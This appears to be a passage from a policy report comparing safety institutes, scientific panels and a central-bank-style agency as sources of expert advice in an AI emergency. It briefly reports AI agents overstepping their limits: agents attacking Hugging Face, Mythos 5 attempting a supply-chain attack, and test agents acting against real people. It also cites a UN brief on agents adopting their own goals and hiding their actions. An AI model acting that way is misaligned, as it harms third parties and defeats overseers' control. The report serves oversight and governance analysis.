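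Pairs of countries cooperate more closely. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI's record of its partnerships. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. AISI also signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, about a month before the Medicare breach.

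An agreement on how to measure models does not oblige anyone to share warnings about them. If the emergency involved an unreleased American model, a foreign institute could examine it only with the company's consent, and perhaps the US government's. In June 2026, the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's most capable models. The network is therefore most useful when anyone can download the model, or when a member that already has access is free to share what it knows.

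### Depending on companies and ministers

AISI's own access to models proved fragile in September. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations before release but not to AISI, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was apparently the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "unserious" to build a UK strategy on AISI for more than the next two years, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

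One withheld model may be an exception. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. Voluntary access can also be extensive. In 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A company under legal compulsion might hand over little more than the order named.

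A company's goodwill seems least dependable in an emergency, when it may be facing lawsuits and a frightened public. Even when OpenAI invited investigators after the Hugging Face attack, it limited what they could examine. If Mythos 5.1 caused an emergency, AISI would have to spend the first hours learning about a model it could have studied beforehand. Legal powers to compel evidence would help, though a British order might not reach a model on American servers.

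Ministers can redirect an institute as easily as companies can withhold a model, and the renaming of the UK and US institutes shows how freely they do it. So far the technical work has largely continued. The UK's AISI has survived a change of government and still studies loss of control under its new name, the AI Security Institute. Ministerial control also allows a faster response, since a minister can move every tester from research to the emergency the same afternoon.

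Using an AI safety institute as the emergency adviser makes the advice harder to trust. AISI's founders wanted safer AI to increase adoption, and the institute is part of a department that promotes the technology. If it announced during an emergency that a popular model was safe to leave running, people could reasonably wonder whether ministers had wanted that answer. AISI publishes its test methods and caveats, which allows outsiders to check such a claim later, but probably not on the day. A law protecting the institute from interference or abolition would address part of the problem.

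### Testers as incident advisers

Advising during an incident also takes different skills from running a good test. Testers choose their question, repeat the test and publish when they are ready. In an incident, the records are incomplete, and the minister wants an answer before the analysis is finished.

AISI had some experience of this in the summer of 2026, when agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It did not publish its study of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack until 23 October, long after the first disclosure. A thorough explanation may always take that long, but a minister would need a provisional one within hours. The incident also suggests that an institute that runs dangerous models could cause the emergency it is supposed to advise on. The government would then need other experts, at least to judge the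 institute's part in events.

But many of the testers' skills should carry over. AISI's staff routinely read long records of what agents did and why, the same kind of reading that the outside investigators at OpenAI had to do in six days. AISI has also built a tool, Transect, for following an agent's work and checking interpretations against the record, and it used information from earlier incidents in its evaluation of Astra. Where its staff lack experience advising victims, they can work with people who have it, as they did with the NCSC in December.

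No one has tested whether AISI and the NCSC can do this under time pressure. The government could find out through an inexpensive exercise that gives them an incomplete set of logs and six hours to advise a fictional minister.

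## Using a scientific panel: consensus reports and formal alerts

Ministers can rename an AI safety institute or change its work, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt its advice. They have less control over a scientific panel, whose members usually work elsewhere and serve in a personal capacity. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which United Nations University (2025) describes as the main vehicle for international consensus on climate change. The IPCC is also known for taking years to produce its reports.

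Two newer panels deal with AI. The United Nations panel writes reports, and the European Union panel can also send a formal warning about a particular model. The members of both were already in office when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack gives some idea of how each panel responds when an AI system causes trouble.

### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. It produces consensus reports, which are assessments of published evidence whose wording a large group of authors, and sometimes governments, must accept. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change went through six steps:

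1. Experts met in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it that September.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominated authors. The final team had 234.
3. The authors wrote a first draft, and outside experts sent about 23,000 comments on it in 2019.
4. They wrote a second draft and a summary for policymakers. Experts and governments sent about 51,000 comments in 2020.
5. Governments sent about 3,000 more comments on the final draft of the summary in spring 2021.
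6. From 26 July to 6 August 2021, government delegates went through the summary line by line with the authors and approved it by consensus.

The process took 51 months, somewhat longer than planned because of the pandemic. It was only one part of a cycle that ran from 2015 to 2023 and produced several reports. A cycle normally lasts five to seven years.

The authors spent most of the time reading, drafting and answering comments. They had to reply in writing to about 78,000 comments, roughly 330 per author. The IPCC publishes the comments with the replies, so a scientist who objected to a passage can find out why the authors kept it. This is slow, but it gives experts outside the author team a reason to accept the result.

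Approval by governments took only twelve days, but a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation. Any government can also delay a sentence it dislikes, although the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. At the 2014 session on cutting emissions, delegates removed figures grouping countries by income from the summary. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

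The IPCC can work faster on a narrower question. It agreed in April 2016 to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming, and governments approved the summary two and a half years later, in October 2018. Reviewers still sent about 42,000 comments. Shortening the reviews would probably save an IPCC report more time than dropping the approval session. But an emergency may last only a week, in which case twelve days of line-by-line approval alone would make the advice useless.

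### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI copies some of this design and leaves out the slowest parts. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, but filling the seats took almost six months. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the secretary-general proposed 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that they serve until February 2029. A government that began recruiting experts this way after an emergency had started would not have a panel in place before the emergency ended.

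Neither governments nor the UN approve the panel's findings. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and no country can have more than two members. The secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel would let all states take part in AI debates on an equal footing whatever their technological capacity, according to Euronews (2026). Most governments have no technical institute that can test a frontier model, so in an emergency a UN panel may be their only source of independent advice.

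Leaving out government approval makes the panel faster but also easier for a government to ignore. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The American vote against the appointments is an early sign of difficulty. Most of the companies whose models could cause an emergency are based in the United States, and its government has not accepted the panel's members or the wording of its reports.

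The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had described the work to the General Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and most attended two or three meetings a week. After an in-person meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each working group formed what Bengio called an agile group, which met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions. Any other member could attend.

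Ressa said that scientists from different countries had agreed remarkably easily on most issues, but that consensus among 40 people still had a drawback. "You build toward the center," she told the delegates, because the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She asked them to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point.

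An annual report can reasonably state a cautious minimum, since the next edition can raise it. That minimum is less useful to a health minister deciding whether to disconnect working hospitals. She needs to know what the experts think is most likely and how bad the worst plausible case is, and a large group would probably find the worst case hardest to agree on.

### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack

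Between annual reports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can write shorter thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, uses the Hugging Face attack to examine how people might lose control of AI agents. The panel released it on 21 September 2026, 72 days after the attack began and 62 days after OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

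The panel had to wait for much of that time. The brief relies on disclosures by both companies and on the outside investigation at OpenAI. OpenAI and the investigators did not publish their reports until 26 August. The panel may have started writing before then. It may also have timed the release for the week when world leaders gathered in New York, in which case it could have finished sooner. Either way, 40 experts from around the world published an assessment of a complicated incident 26 days after the main evidence appeared.

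They saved some time by publishing an "advance unedited version", which they can correct later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* similarly suggests that the panel release urgent reports as preliminary drafts once a working group has approved them. Readers of such drafts get the findings earlier but cannot be sure the next version will keep them.

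The brief concludes that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It reviews safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but recommends none of them, because the panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. An emergency adviser could work within that limit by explaining what each option would probably do, as long as someone had asked about the options actually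 being considered.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to how the panel framed the incident. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company, they say, gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which led to harmful shortcuts. In their view, the brief presents a familiar failure of security and oversight as a puzzle about the model, which draws attention away from the company's liability. They also object that the brief treats text written by agents as evidence of motives. The panel warned readers that words such as "seek" and "cheat" were shorthand, but elsewhere it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

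The criticism about liability matters more after an emergency than during one. An official trying to contain the agents needs to predict what they will do next, and knowing who is liable would not help her do that. The criticism about motives matters sooner, because a wrong account of the agents' goals could lead her to protect the wrong systems. A panel that takes months can hear such objections before it publishes, but one that must answer within a day will mostly hear them afterwards.

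The same three critics and two colleagues had already questioned the panel's independence in July, despite the panel's freedom from government approval. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the report left unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

The UN calls the panel an early-warning system but has published no emergency procedure for it. A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution, United Nations (2025), provides for annual reports, thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", working groups, informal consultation of outside experts and up to two updates a year to the General Assembly. It does not specify who could convene the members at short notice or how soon they would have to respond. The panel's remit also excludes military AI. The members could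 decide to write a brief in three days, since no rule sets a minimum time, but a government could not rely on them to do so, and nobody would have to send them evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a separate project, though Bengio chairs it too. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers decide what the report says. An advisory panel with representatives of about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development comments on drafts, but its members cannot veto the text.

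The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out procedures under which the writers should seek consensus and describe disagreements among experts objectively. If differences remain, the report can note dissenting views, so one unconvinced adviser doesn't have to delay publication and readers still learn of the disagreement.

Even so, a yearly report fell behind the technology, and the project added shorter Key Updates. The first, on new capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed 41 days later. Because both covered trends over several months, the interval shows how often the team could publish but is little evidence of how fast it could explain an unfamiliar event.

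The updates could still help people prepare for an emergency. An expert who has read last month's update needs less time to catch up than one who relies on last year's full report, and ministers who have seen the group's earlier work may be more willing to believe its members when they call.

### The EU's scientific panel

Unlike the other two, the EU panel has a legal route from an expert's suspicion to a regulator's decision. The EU's AI Act set up the panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks.

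The European Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Applications had opened on 16 June 2025 and closed that September (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before August 2026, when the Commission's full powers over AI companies would begin. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year, so it could not send any alerts.

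#### Choosing members and managing conflicts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. During their term, they may not be employed by any AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and update the declaration when those interests change. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

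The rule on contracts could be hard to apply in an emergency, because the outsiders who know a model best have often tested it under an agreement with the company. Hjalmar Wijk, a member of the panel, was one of the three investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the Hugging Face attack. If a similar attack happened again, the panel would want his knowledge, but some readers might prefer that he not judge a company whose terms of access he had negotiated. The secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, could decide such cases for each major company in advance rather than in the first hours of an emergency.

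Under the panel's national quotas, each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have one to three members if it has suitable applicants, and together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small state had an expert in frontier AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules and choose specialists who had tested models outside the companies. The Commission seems to have found some, since besides Wijk the members include Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, both AI safety organisations. A wide spread of nationalities could also help in an emergency, since a government may trust a warning more readily if someone it knows voted for it.

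Qualified applicants who are not given a seat go on a reserve list. The regulation mentions the list only as a source of replacements for dismissed members, and those on it have no contract to do anything else, so it is not a surge roster.

#### What a qualified alert requires

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the relevant part of the AI Act, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

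- a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level"; or
- a model meets the Act's conditions for having systemic risk, chiefly because its capabilities are among the most advanced. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The alert must name a contact at the company that provides the model, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel thinks relevant. The standard of proof, "reason to suspect", is low and well suited to an emergency, because the experts don't have to show that harm has occurred or agree on its cause.

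The voting rule is more demanding. A simple majority of all members must support the alert, so a panel of 60 needs 31 yes votes however many members vote. If only 40 respond in August, more than three-quarters of them must vote yes. The panel can write more specific procedures of its own, and the regulation also lets it use a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. It is unclear whether silence could count towards the 31 votes, and the panel should find out before it needs to issue an alert.

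Once the alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information at any time before deciding. The alert is then incomplete until the information arrives, and the two weeks seem to restart that day. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

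#### An alert day by day

Suppose a security firm publishes evidence that a popular frontier model can break into hospital software by itself. The regulation sets the voting threshold and the two-week limit, but the other timings below are guesses.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The firm publishes its evidence |
| 1 | Three panel members start drafting an alert |
| 3 | They send the draft to all 60 members |
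| 4 | The 31st member votes yes, and the panel sends the alert |
| 10 | The AI Office asks for the technical records behind the claim |
| 13 | The members supply them, which completes the alert |
| 27 | The AI Office reaches its deadline for a decision |

Without the request for records, the deadline would fall on day 18. Even then, the decision might only be to demand documents from the company, which would need time to produce them. A minister with three days to decide about her hospitals would get nothing from the formal procedure in time.

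The AI Office has at most two weeks to decide, but it could do so the same afternoon. The panel could also act faster if its members had a draft form ready and had agreed on how to vote at a weekend. The main weakness is that nothing obliges the AI Office to hurry when the danger is immediate. The same two-week limit applies whether a model may have crossed a technical threshold or is already helping criminals attack hospitals.

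The alert also goes to the AI Office, not to the minister. Her country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act nationally, can ask for the panel's help, but the AI Office has up to two weeks to process that request before anyone starts work.

The delay would be longer if only the company had the evidence. A panel member with a formal assignment can ask the Commission to demand it, but at least a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, must agree. The AI Office can again take two weeks over the request, and the company then needs time to reply. In an urgent case, the members would do better to send the alert based on suspicion and leave the AI Office to demand the records with its own powers.

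#### Emergencies that an alert might miss

An alert must name the provider, which the panel may not be able to do early in an emergency. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but nobody publicly linked it to OpenAI until OpenAI did so on 21 July. For those five days the panel could not have completed an alert, even though its members had good reason to be worried. They could have telephoned the AI Office, but a call does not trigger any deadlines.

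An escaped model that the company never released might fall outside the procedure, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A lawyer could argue that a model loose on the internet is no longer a research model, but an emergency would be a bad time to start that argument.

There is no public sign that the panel has ever sent an alert. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention one, though the AI Office could have received one without announcing it. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. That was 90 days after the Hugging Face attack began and 15 days after Australians learned of the Medicare breach. The panel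 can evidently meet about incidents when it wants to, but no published account shows how long the meeting took to arrange or what advice it produced.

### Whether panels have to be slow

The outputs of these panels took anything from weeks to years.

| Output | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC physical science report, 2021 | Authors, then all member governments on the summary | 51 months from the scoping meeting |
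| IPCC report on 1.5°C, 2018 | The same | 30 months from accepting the request |
| International AI Safety Report, interim version | The writers | About 6 months from the summit |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Broad consensus of 40 members | 4 months from the first meeting |
| UN panel's first brief | The UN panel | 26 days from the main evidence, 72 from the attack |
| EU qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | No case known; up to 2 weeks for the AI Office to decide |

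The times are measured from different starting points, and a climate report covers far more research than a brief about one incident, so the differences do not measure how efficient each panel is. They do help to separate several causes of delay that are easily confused when all these bodies are called "panels".

Breadth seems to be the largest cause of delay. The UN panel took four months to cover seven subjects, but at most two months, counting from OpenAI's admission, to cover one attack. Its members also knew each other by then, which must have helped. An emergency panel would normally face a few specific questions, such as whether a model is still spreading or whether shutting it down would work, and could leave child safety and the labour market to the annual report.

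Government approval takes less time than people often assume. The final session took twelve days of a 51-month process, although governments also commented on drafts and approved the outline. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report dropped government approval, and their first reports still took months. In an emergency, however, even two days of negotiation between governments could be too long, and the governments with the most to lose from the advice would have the most reason to negotiate. An emergency panel therefore has to issue its advice without government approval and accept that some governments will feel free to ignore it.

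None of the three AI panels requires unanimity. The UN panel seeks broad consensus, the International AI Safety Report can note dissent, and the EU panel votes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the UN panel adopt its annual report by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, with footnotes for those who disagreed. Voting is faster, but a warning that passes by 31 votes to 29 will persuade fewer people than one that nobody opposed. Ressa's account suggests that seeking agreement affects the content of a panel's advice as much as its timing, so voting might also produce blunter advice.

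Part-time membership would probably cause the most harmful delays in the first hours of an emergency. The EU pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who start an alert on their own initiative appear to do it unpaid, on top of their ordinary jobs. They promise to respond to messages and meet the panel's timelines, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to be on call. Several bodies may also want the same people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. If all three called emergency meetings at the same time, he could properly attend only one. Paying a few members to be on duty each week, with named deputies, would remove much of the delay at little cost.

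These panels rely on published evidence, and of all their delays, the one this causes is the closest to inherent. The IPCC assesses existing papers by other scientists, and the draft UN resolution likewise tasked its panel with "synthesizing and analyzing existing research". In the first days of an emergency there is no research to synthesise. The UN panel could write about the Hugging Face attack within weeks because three investigators had already spent six days inside OpenAI and published what they found. If the panel's members had met on 17 July, they would have had little to read except Hugging Face's disclosure, even with unlimited time and perfect agreement.

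## Using an independent agency modelled on a central bank

A central bank acts in a crisis without waiting for published research. It employs economists and traders full time, collects its own data and can buy assets the same day. Ministers also find it harder to interfere with a central bank than with an AI safety institute. The model therefore appeals to people who want advice to be both fast and trusted. The case for central bank independence began with the problem of governments breaking their promises.

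### Why governments delegate

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by picking the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a rule, because people plan around what they expect it to do. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied this to inflation. In their model, the government tries to minimise

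cost = (a/2) × π² − b × (π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b how much the government gains from surprising people, since surprise inflation briefly raises employment.

If a = 1 and b = 4, the government always minimises its loss, once wages are fixed, by choosing inflation of b/a, or 4%. If people had expected zero inflation, the loss would be −8, which is a gain. But people can work out what the government will choose, so they expect 4%, nobody is surprised, and the loss is 8. If the government could have bound itself to zero inflation, the loss would have been zero.

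Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker with a = 4 would choose 1% inflation, and the public's loss would be only 0.5. But Rogoff's model also includes unexpected shocks, and this banker does too little to support employment in a recession. The best choice is therefore someone who is stricter on inflation than the public but still gives weight to employment.

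The AI version would concern honesty. A minister promises to tell people promptly if a model is dangerous. If one is, saying so would hurt a valuable industry and perhaps her own career, so she is tempted to play down the danger. Hospitals and companies know this, so they discount her reassurances, even the true ones. An adviser with nothing to gain from reassuring anyone would be easier to believe.

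The temptation and the public's suspicion both seem real, but people learn about the temptation more slowly than in economics, because AI emergencies are rare, whereas workers negotiate wages every year. The larger difference is that a central bank sets interest rates itself, while an adviser leaves the decision to the minister, who can ignore the advice or keep it secret. The argument therefore supports letting experts publish without permission more than it supports giving them power over AI companies. Rogoff's warning also applies, since a body chosen for its caution would probably recommend too many shutdowns.

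The evidence from economics is suggestive. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that a strong financial sector, which dislikes inflation, might have produced both the independence and the low inflation. If he is right, a law granting independence may achieve little in a country without that support. An AI advisory body could face the same problem, since it would have few natural defenders as powerful as the banks.

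### The parts of independence

Independence is several arrangements that a legislature can grant separately.

| Part | At a central bank | For an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | US Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms | Members could outlast a minister, but 14 years is too long for knowledge of AI |
| Protection from dismissal | The president needs a cause to remove a governor | Members could deliver bad news without losing their jobs |
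| Own income | The Federal Reserve sets its own budget | A levy on AI companies could pay for staff on call |
| Own data | The Bank of England can require figures from banks | The body could demand records of tests and incidents |
| Choice of means | The UK government sets a 2% inflation target and the Bank chooses interest rates | Ministers could set the questions, and experts the methods and wording |

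Money and data mainly help a body act faster, while terms of office and protection from dismissal mainly make it more trusted. Measures that build trust usually slow a body down, but these cause almost no delay during an emergency because the legislature grants them beforehand. Appointments can be slow, though, and if politicians must approve each member, a seat may be empty when the emergency comes.

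A levy on AI companies frees the body from the finance ministry, but a body whose income rises with those companies' sales would have some reason to want the sales to continue. A fixed charge set for several years would weaken that link.

### The gilt-market intervention of 2022

The Bank of England showed what these arrangements can do at short notice in September 2022, when the market for UK government bonds (gilts) began to break down after the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts on 23 September. Over four days, the return investors demanded on 30-year gilts rose about twice as far as in the market panic at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout 'unprecedented'* (Dunton, 2022).

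When the return investors demand on gilts (UK government bonds) rises, the price of gilts falls. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to hold more gilts than they could otherwise afford. As prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds sold gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further.

On the evening of Tuesday 27 September, fund managers told the Bank that several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. The Independent reported that Bank officials worked through the night with the Treasury on a plan. Late on Wednesday morning, five days after the budget, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts each working day until 14 October, or up to £65 billion in all.

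The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, recommended action that morning. The Bank's senior officials ran the operation and briefed the separate committee that sets interest rates. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. None of them had to find staff, invent a way of buying gilts or ask Parliament for a new power. The Bank had been buying gilts at auction since 2009 to support the economy, although Cunliffe (2022), the deputy governor responsible, confirmed to Parliament that it had never before intervened in the gilt market to protect financial stability.

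The yield on 30-year gilts fell by about a percentage point on the day of the announcement. On 10 and 11 October, the Bank raised its daily limit and began buying gilts whose payments rise with inflation, to help LDI funds deal with their remaining risks. Stapleton's *BoE responds to Treasury Committee on expanded emergency bond buying* gives the Bank's reasons. The Bank stopped buying on 14 October as promised, although the pensions industry had asked for more time. By then it had spent £19.3 billion, less than a third of the original overall limit, and it later sold the gilts at a profit.

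It is hard to say how bad things would have become without the Bank's intervention. Cunliffe told MPs that the market could have broken down in a fire sale, but several industry experts disputed that pension funds were near collapse (Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*). Cunliffe also confirmed that the Bank had never run stress tests on LDI funds. It had known for years that their borrowing was a risk, but other regulators supervised the funds and the pension schemes. So the Bank learned from the firms in trouble how urgent the problem was, much as a government today would learn of an AI emergency from the company that caused it.

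The fund managers had a good reason to call the Bank, because it could save them. An AI company that calls an expert body, however, may lose a product or be prosecuted. For AI companies to call as promptly, the body would need either to offer something in return, such as technical help or some legal protection for early reports, or to have the power to punish them for not reporting.

The Bank's staff and money mattered more that night than its independence. It worked closely with the Treasury, whose own policy had set off the crisis, and needed the Treasury's guarantee. In public, the Bank tactfully blamed a "significant repricing" of UK and global assets (Maddock-Jones, 2022, *Bank of England responds to Treasury Committee's questioning over bond buying intervention*). Its independence probably did help people believe that the Bank would stop buying bonds on the promised date and was not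 simply financing the chancellor's tax cuts.

### Recommendations to follow or explain

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a power that would suit an advisory body that can't intervene directly, as the Bank can by buying government bonds. The committee can make certain recommendations to the two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, on a "comply or explain" basis. A regulator must follow such a recommendation as soon as practicable or publicly explain why it won't. In June 2014, for example, the committee recommended limiting mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of lenders' new home loans, and both regulators acted on it.

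The device is somewhat less effective than this record suggests, because the heads of both regulators sit on the committee and help write the recommendations they receive. The Prudential Regulation Authority is also part of the Bank. An AI adviser would send its recommendations to a cyber agency or a health ministry that had taken no part in its discussions, and could expect more refusals.

The duty also doesn't bind the Treasury, although the committee can send it ordinary recommendations. In an AI emergency, a minister may well make the decision, and a legislature could extend the duty to ministers. US law similarly requires the secretary of transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, though an emergency version would need a deadline in hours.

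Suppose the experts recommend disconnecting hospitals from the internet because a model is attacking them. The health minister could refuse within six hours on the grounds that cancelled operations would kill more patients than the attack. That is a proper reason for an elected official to give. Publishing it at once might reveal to the attackers which hospitals were still exposed, so the law could let her give her reason to a small parliamentary committee first and publish it later.

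Requiring a minister to justify in writing any refusal of the experts' advice causes little delay, because she can act before she finishes writing. But it gives a cautious minister an incentive to follow bad advice, since she doesn't have to justify following it. The experts could make disagreement easier by stating how confident they are and publishing any minority view alongside their advice. They should also reserve the requirement for a few serious recommendations, because a ministry that receives one every week will learn to refuse them with a form letter.

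### Proposals for AI bodies on financial models

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) makes the best-known proposal for an AI body modelled on a financial one. It calls for a Geotechnology Stability Board based on the Financial Stability Board, an international board of officials that the G20 countries set up in 2009. The new board would bring together national regulators and standard-setting bodies, pool expertise to prevent or respond to AI crises, and deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial regulators deal with banks that are too big to fail.

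The Financial Stability Board differs from a central bank in almost every respect that mattered on 28 September 2022. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so governments take part in its decisions. It works by consensus, its recommendations have no legal force, and it cannot buy assets. An AI equivalent could quickly tell a dozen governments about an escaped model if one of them already knew. It would struggle to reach a view that an important member disliked. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted a scientific panel, which could supply independent analysis, though panels are subject to delays too.

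Other proposals are for national bodies. In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called in 2023 for an independent oversight body to license advanced AI. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 instead proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy, to which developers would have to submit information. This programme would not be independent, because the president can dismiss the energy secretary at any time.

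### Where the analogy weakens

A central bank can be independent partly because everyone can check its results. If UK inflation misses the 2% target by more than a percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must explain why in an open letter. AI safety has no comparable measure. People disagree about which harms count, and a year without an emergency may mean that the experts did well or that none was going to happen anyway.

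Financial stability has no single measure either, and the Financial Policy Committee has worked without one since its creation. That probably makes it a better model for an AI adviser than the committee that sets interest rates. But without a single measure, the Financial Policy Committee is harder to hold to account, and an AI adviser would be too. One remedy is to judge the adviser on things it can control, such as whether its advice arrived within the promised time. The adviser could also put probabilities on its claims. Real emergencies will be too few to test those probabilities, but outsiders could check over many exercises whether events it called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

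An AI adviser would also have no balance sheet. The Bank calmed investors partly because it can create the money it spends. They had no reason to doubt that it could buy £65 billion of gilts, which is partly why it needed to buy only £19.3 billion. If an AI adviser announces that an escaped model is under control, people will believe it only if they trust its evidence or know that another agency can shut the model down. Computing power for tests, a list of extra staff to call on in an emergency, and contracts with cloud companies that let it preserve evidence immediately would be more useful to the adviser than money. These would improve its advice, but announcing that a model is under control would still not help to control it, whereas a promise to buy gilts can itself steady the market.

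The remaining objection is democratic, since voters might object to Rogoff's central banker for the same reason she is useful, which is that she doesn't share the public's preferences. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that politicians should delegate power to an independent agency only if they can state its goal clearly and society broadly agrees on it. He would also leave major choices about values, or about who gains and who loses, to elected politicians. Deciding whether to shut down a model that millions of people rely on fails that test, but estimating what will happen if the government leaves it running comes much closer to passing. This suggests giving the experts' analysis strong protection but giving the experts no power to issue orders.

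### Pressure on the Federal Reserve and the American rulings

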